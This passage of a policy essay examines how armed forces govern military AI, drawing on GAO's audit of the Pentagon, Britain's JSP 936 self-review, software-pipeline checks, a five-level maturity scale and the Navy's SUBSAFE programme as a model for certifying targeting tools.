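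Ukraine divides the work differently. Its Brave1 marketplace lets military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI surveillance systems. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each product must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review before the state funds or markets it there. The centre can then check a product once, and hundreds of units can buy it quickly. Few details of the review are public, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is. A product that passed for reconnaissance would need another review if a unit wanted to use it for attacks.

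### Checks built into software pipelines

A software pipeline is an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases a program whenever a developer changes it. Traceability is easy to automate this way because a program can check whether a record exists. The army could set the pipeline to block any version of the launcher tool that fails to save a test nomination, or whose model differs from the one in the approval. The second check would have blocked version 5 even if everyone had forgotten the rule.

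The Pentagon now relies heavily on such checks. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed new software rules on 31 August 2026, and they took effect on 8 September (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) delegates decisions to the "lowest practical level" and uses automatically generated evidence to verify that teams comply. This is a promising way to resolve the conflict between central and local control, because teams can choose how to work as long as they all produce the same kind of evidence.

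The rules also cover AI-written code, which they treat as "unverified input". It must go through review and security testing about as rigorous as for human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and developers remain fully accountable for the result.

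There was already demand for such rules. In March, CDAO and the Army had asked companies for AI coding tools for the department's developers, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Enterprise-Scale AI Coding Tools Across Defense Department* (2026). The Department of War's guidance, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, acknowledges that teams are adopting AI "faster than governance can keep pace" and that this creates uncertainty about where human accountability begins and ends.

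Human approval could become a bottleneck or a formality. Suppose ten developers each produce 2,000 lines of AI-written code a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time reviewers could do. If only a tenth of the code is critical, one reviewer can manage. It then matters a great deal who decides which code is critical, since a team short of reviewers has a reason to classify less of its code that way.

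Automated checks also find only the faults they were designed to detect. The pipeline can confirm that an officer gave a reason for approving a strike, but it would accept "OK" as a reason. It would also have passed version 5 if the army had updated the approval and the test measured only the average error rate. The Department of War still requires periodic, independent government tests of cyber security for this kind of reason, and an army should keep independent field trials of targeting tools.

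Sharing evidence between teams carries a related risk. Under the September rules, officials who authorise software accept standard evidence from other parts of the department instead of repeating the assessment. This saves a lot of work, but if the original test missed a fault, every office that relies on it will miss the fault too. The evidence has to list remaining risks, but that list can include only the risks somebody has noticed.

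The rules do not apply to software funded as research or prototypes until it enters acquisition or operational use. Developers need some freedom to experiment, and most experiments never reach a unit. But if the launcher tool began as a prototype and its developers kept no record of the training images, nobody could reconstruct that record when the army wanted to use the tool in war. Keeping a list of the images from the first experiment onwards would take very little effort.

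## How far armed forces have got and what maturity would mean

Outsiders rarely get to check whether an army follows its own rules for AI. The fullest public check so far is GAO's two-year audit of the Pentagon, published in October 2026. Britain's defence ministry has reviewed itself, and most other armed forces have published little beyond principles.

### GAO's audit of the Pentagon

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two commands and three agencies. The cases included software that recognises targets automatically and AI agents. The main answers, which EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports, were these:

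| Question about the use case | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the component taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | 10 yes |
| Has it set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 yes |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
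| Do any of the system's requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The tenets are the six headings of the Pentagon's 2022 plan, such as governance and requirements validation. Formally creating an oversight body takes little more than a memo, so it isn't surprising that nine components had done it or started, but identifying a system's risks takes people who have studied the system. The four cases with no matching requirements are probably the most serious finding, because testers can check only what somebody has required. The three respondents who didn't know about monitoring may have had colleagues who did, but their not knowing is still a bad sign.

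GAO cautions that its ten cases, less than 3% of the 378 use cases the department reported in February 2026, can't show how common these gaps are. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. The components also answered before Hegseth's January strategy, so practice may have improved or worsened since.

The figure of 378 is uncertain too. Officials told GAO that the real number was probably higher. GAO had earlier found that the Pentagon's inventory left out classified activities, which probably include most targeting tools.

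Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete as of April 2026, almost four years after the plan was adopted. The number completed is a poor measure of progress because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. According to GAO, one of the first tasks that Pentagon components completed was designating or hiring someone to lead the work.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where components were supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division in charge of it had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, the Air Force had trouble getting other components to share their practices as it built its own governance structure. The council is meeting again, but Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that it "is at risk of lapsing again" because no charter sets its duties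 or how often it meets.

Only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled by February 2026, which helps explain how one toolkit could displace months of meetings. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while CDAO was restructuring. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their models.

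GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, and GAO has set no completion date. The agreement is only weak evidence that anything will change soon. GAO (2023) had already found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workforce, and GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out those earlier recommendations.

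### Britain's review of itself

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements that British defence organisations wrote about their own AI practice under JSP 936. It describes the ministry's progress as "at a formative stage".

Within about a year, all 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had added the requirements of JSP 936 to checks they already carried out. A few also had more junior responsible AI officers, who pass on guidance and report incidents. This seems promising, because a senior officer in London is unlikely to hear that a tool keeps flagging buses by mistake unless someone in the unit has the job of reporting it.

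The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people. Some senior officers depended on experts who helped them alongside their main jobs. Staff were still turning the policy into guidance for particular uses, and organisations wanted more consistent contract terms.

These admissions are fairly credible, since an organisation has little reason to invent weaknesses, although one that wants a bigger budget has a reason to complain about staffing. The favourable findings are harder to assess. The ministry concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but it publishes no count of systems, incidents or refusals to check this against. The organisations are supposed to hold evidence that an auditor could examine, but the review doesn't mention any auditor having done so. The review also urges the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations"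 without listing them.

A minority of the organisations reported that they were not yet using AI. That is plausible for a pipeline agency's official projects, but its staff may well be using chatbots.

### Australia and other armed forces

An article on The Cove says Australia has the right defence AI policy but, citing a March 2026 analysis in The Conversation, that it lacks detail on implementation. The Australian forces are still reviewing how to incorporate the policy's principles into their targeting doctrine. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* supports matching controls to risk but questions how the policy's traceability and accountability requirements will work in modern electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving enemy radars.

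In a Defence Connect podcast, officials said that experimental systems run on ranges with physical limiters, and that office systems stay in isolated test environments until staff have vetted them. These are sensible precautions, but the number of systems that failed would be much better evidence of how strict the vetting is.

Less evidence is available elsewhere. No audit like GAO's appears to be public for China, Russia or Israel. Their forces may have better routines than outsiders assume, but outsiders can't confirm this without published records. Warner and Romansky argue in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (2026) that missing definitions and unreliable data hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do.

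### Five levels of maturity

Maturity is the degree to which an organisation applies its guardrails consistently, measures the results and corrects itself. GAO notes that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy directs components to proceed according to "self-assessed maturity levels". Without a common scale, two components could call themselves mature and mean very different things.

Software engineers have had a common maturity scale for decades. In the late 1980s the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing what became the Capability Maturity Model, to help the Pentagon judge whether contractors could deliver working software. Its five levels are initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. The table adapts them to guardrails and applies them to version 5 of the launcher-finding tool, which flags half of all buses as launchers.

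| Level | What an inspector would see | What happens when version 5 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | One captain keeps excellent logs and the next headquarters keeps none | An alert officer may notice the buses |
| 2. Repeated | Each headquarters has a routine that continues after people leave, but the routines differ | One headquarters stops using version 5 and doesn't tell the others |
| 3. Defined | Every headquarters uses the same log format, and each tool has a named owner and an approval for one version | Nobody can install version 5 without new tests, but it passes because the standard covers only the average error rate |
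| 4. Measured | The army counts missing logs, rejected flags and planted false flags that officers caught | Analysts see a jump in rejected bus flags within days |
| 5. Self-correcting | The inspector picks an old incident and finds the test, contract and training that the army changed because of it | The army withdraws version 5 everywhere, adds error rates by vehicle type to the standard and retests similar tools |

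An army can't easily skip a maturity level. If one headquarters counts a flag as rejected when an officer dismisses it, and another only when a commander confirms the dismissal, their figures can't be meaningfully added together. The army needs a common definition before it can measure rejections across the force.

It also makes sense to rate each guardrail separately. A force could be at level 4 for logging and level 1 for human checks, and an average of 2.5 would hide that officers are approving nearly everything. A high level doesn't mean the rules are good, because an army could measure and refine its procedures for a use that should be banned.

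### Where the United States and Britain stand

The Pentagon seems to be between levels 1 and 2 overall. On paper it has what level 3 needs, including common principles, a department-wide plan and a council to resolve differences. But the council stopped meeting when its organisers got busy, as one would expect at level 1. Four of the ten use cases had no requirements that matched the common tenets. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring, so some components have probably reached level 2 or better for that guardrail.

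The Pentagon may also be improving in one area while getting worse in another. Its September rules for software development require automatic evidence of compliance, which could bring software security to level 4 if teams follow them. But cuts to its operational test office leave fewer people to judge whether weapons work.

Britain looks closer to level 2, with parts of level 3. It has one detailed directive, a responsible officer in every organisation and a yearly statement, so the routine should outlast any one officer. It falls short of level 3 because organisations still lack guidance for specific uses and consistent contract terms. Without published figures, there is no basis for placing it at level 4.

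Britain's apparent lead is open to doubt, because GAO examined the Pentagon from outside while British organisations wrote about themselves. If the ten American components had written their own statements, they would probably have started by mentioning the nine oversight bodies. An outside audit of the British organisations might also find use cases with no matching requirements. The American system has a strength that this scale doesn't capture, which is that Congress can commission outside audits and GAO can publish them.

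### Figures that would show progress

A ministry could publish a few figures each year without revealing how any particular system fails.

An inventory of military AI systems doesn't show how many systems are missing from it. To estimate this, an auditor could search purchase records and visit bases, then check how many of the systems found appear on the inventory. If 40 out of 50 do, the inventory covers about 80% of systems, and a list of 378 would suggest a true total of about 470. This assumes that the auditor is as likely to find an unlisted system as a listed one. Secret systems are harder to find, so the real coverage would probably be lower.

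**The shares of systems with a named owner and with tests of the current version** should be combined with the inventory figure, because separate percentages can make an army look better prepared than it is. Suppose 95% of systems are on the inventory, 90% have an owner and 60% have test results for the version in use. The share that meets all three conditions could be anywhere from 45% to 60%. An auditor could also phone 20 owners and ask which version their unit is running, since those who don't know are owners in name only.

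The tests need to cover more than the software. Browne and Bailey propose an "AI readiness" assessment for military systems, because the Pentagon's older scale of technological maturity was designed mainly for hardware and leaves out data quality and human trust. Maturity describes an organisation, while readiness describes one system. They would assess each system against five criteria:

- Alignment: it stays within the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target to strike, must respect a no-strike zone, for example.
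- Justified confidence: test results, including its performance under stress, support trusting it for this mission.
- Governance: somebody oversees it throughout its life, can trace changes and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the data used to train and test it represent the conditions it will face. A tool trained only on summer images isn't ready for winter.
- Human readiness: operators have the training and procedures to use it, and know where it fails.

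A system has to reach a minimum on all five criteria, so excellent data can't make up for untrained officers. Browne and Bailey would still let a commander with an urgent need field a system that only partly meets one criterion, as long as the shortfall is known and somebody has a plan to reduce the risk. This exception is reasonable, but the army should count how often commanders use it. The criteria also need thresholds. "Aligned enough" means little until someone specifies how many violations of a no-strike zone, in how many trials, would fail a drone.

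The time from incident to correction should be measured from the first report until the last affected unit has the fix. If one headquarters withdraws a faulty version on day 4 and another keeps using it until day 60, the correction took 60 days. The army should publish the longest times along with the median, since a few very slow corrections may do most of the harm. It should also count faults that recur, or units will close reports quickly without fixing much.

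**Systems refused or withdrawn.** An army that never refuses a system may have very good developers, or it may not be looking hard. If one in ten proposed systems had a serious fault and reviewers caught every one, the chance of 50 proposals in a row passing would be about 0.5%, so a record of 50 approvals and no refusals would be suspicious. Such a record could also arise innocently if teams withdrew weak proposals before the review, so the ministry should count withdrawals too. It should never set a target for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless office tools.

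### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The US Navy has kept one set of strict technical requirements working for more than 60 years. On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) describes what the Navy thinks happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that this didn't delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. At least one probably failed, and the flooding shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

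The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Several of its features would suit military AI:

- A narrow purpose. SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine stays watertight and can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.
- Evidence for every job. Workers record and sign for what they did, and an independent reviewer checks the record. Without it there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".
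- Separate authorities. One office sets the technical requirements, another manages the submarine's cost and schedule, and a third runs the safety programme and its audits. Each can stop a certification until somebody resolves its objection.
- Control of later changes. Anyone who works on a certified part has to follow a procedure that restores its certification.
- Two kinds of audit. Inspectors check individual submarines, and separately check whether each shipyard and office is capable of doing certifiable work.

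For the launcher-finding tool, a narrow purpose might be to prevent strikes on vehicles that are not launchers. The certified parts would include the image model, the officers' screen and the maps they rely on. A program manager under pressure to deliver version 5 on time could not have overruled a safety office that objected to the bus results.

SUBSAFE's record is impressive. Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified, as NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance command, confirms. SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the loss rate had already fallen. Only three submarines, the *Cochino*, the *Stickleback* and the *Thresher*, sank in the 18 years after the Second World War. But at that rate the Navy would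 still have lost six or seven in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, based on records that the Navy began releasing in 2020, also concludes that the programme could have prevented the loss of the *Thresher*.

The Navy had to work to keep SUBSAFE effective. It ordered a review in 1984 and later found that past success had made people complacent. Sullivan recalled that "standards were beginning to be seen as goals". The Navy had set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985, and its audits helped to expose the problem. The Navy looked for decline in its own program and acted on what it found, which is close to level 5. The Pentagon's AI council could have benefited from the same kind of review and correction in 2024.

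AI differs from submarines in some important ways. A hull changes mainly when a shipyard works on it, while a supplier may replace an AI model every month. If certification takes 60 days and a new version arrives every 30, the army will always be using either an old version or an uncertified one. Engineers can find a bad joint with ultrasound, but they have no equally dependable way to find a bad part of a neural network. Enemies also study an AI system's weaknesses and adapt to them, a problem that doesn't arise when protecting a hull from seawater.

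The people at risk are different too. Designers and senior managers often go to sea on a new submarine's trials, so their own safety depends on its pipes, whereas the people who approve a targeting tool are unlikely to be hit by a mistaken strike. A clean record would also be much weaker evidence of safety for a targeting tool, because a mistaken strike is easier to miss than a sunken submarine.

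SUBSAFE has handled some software, since newer submarines use computers to steer and control depth. For AI, a practical compromise would be to apply SUBSAFE's strictest methods to the parts that change slowly, such as the program that saves each nomination and the lock that blocks unapproved versions, and to rely on retesting for the model itself. This would give less assurance than a certified hull does, which is a reason to keep human checks around the model even when it tests well.

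### Whether maturity scores reward paperwork

People who have worked under such schemes often complain that organisations learn to produce the documents that assessors want. In 1994 the software tester James Bach argued that successful companies such as Microsoft and Apple would probably have scored at the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model, because they didn't manage their requirements documents the way it prescribed. Browne and Bailey concede that formal governance can be "merely box-checking". An army under pressure to reach level 3 could appoint an owner for every tool, fill in every form and still give its officers only one minute per flag.

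Bach's examples are less worrying for armies than for software companies. A company can succeed by having brilliant staff and fixing its mistakes after release, but a targeting unit changes its staff every two years and can't undo a strike. The general complaint is still right, and the best answer is to base the score on tests the inspector runs, without letting documents make up for a bad result. The inspector could arrive unannounced, choose an old nomination and ask the headquarters to reproduce it, or slip 20 false flags into the day's queue. Officers who catch 90% of false flags would usually reject about 18 of the 20, while officers who catch only half would reject at least 18 about once in 5,000 attempts.

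SUBSAFE also shows that paperwork can be valuable when people produce it as part of the work. A signed test record for a joint is useful because the worker fills it in while testing the joint, and somebody else checks it. A form that a unit could complete just as well without doing the work is a good candidate for removal.

If commanders lose promotions over low scores, they will discourage people from reporting incidents. It would be safer for the army to judge units on how quickly they correct the faults they report, and to use low scores mainly to decide which units need more staff. The complaint is probably reason enough not to score low-risk office software, because the work would outweigh the harm from any likely mistake.
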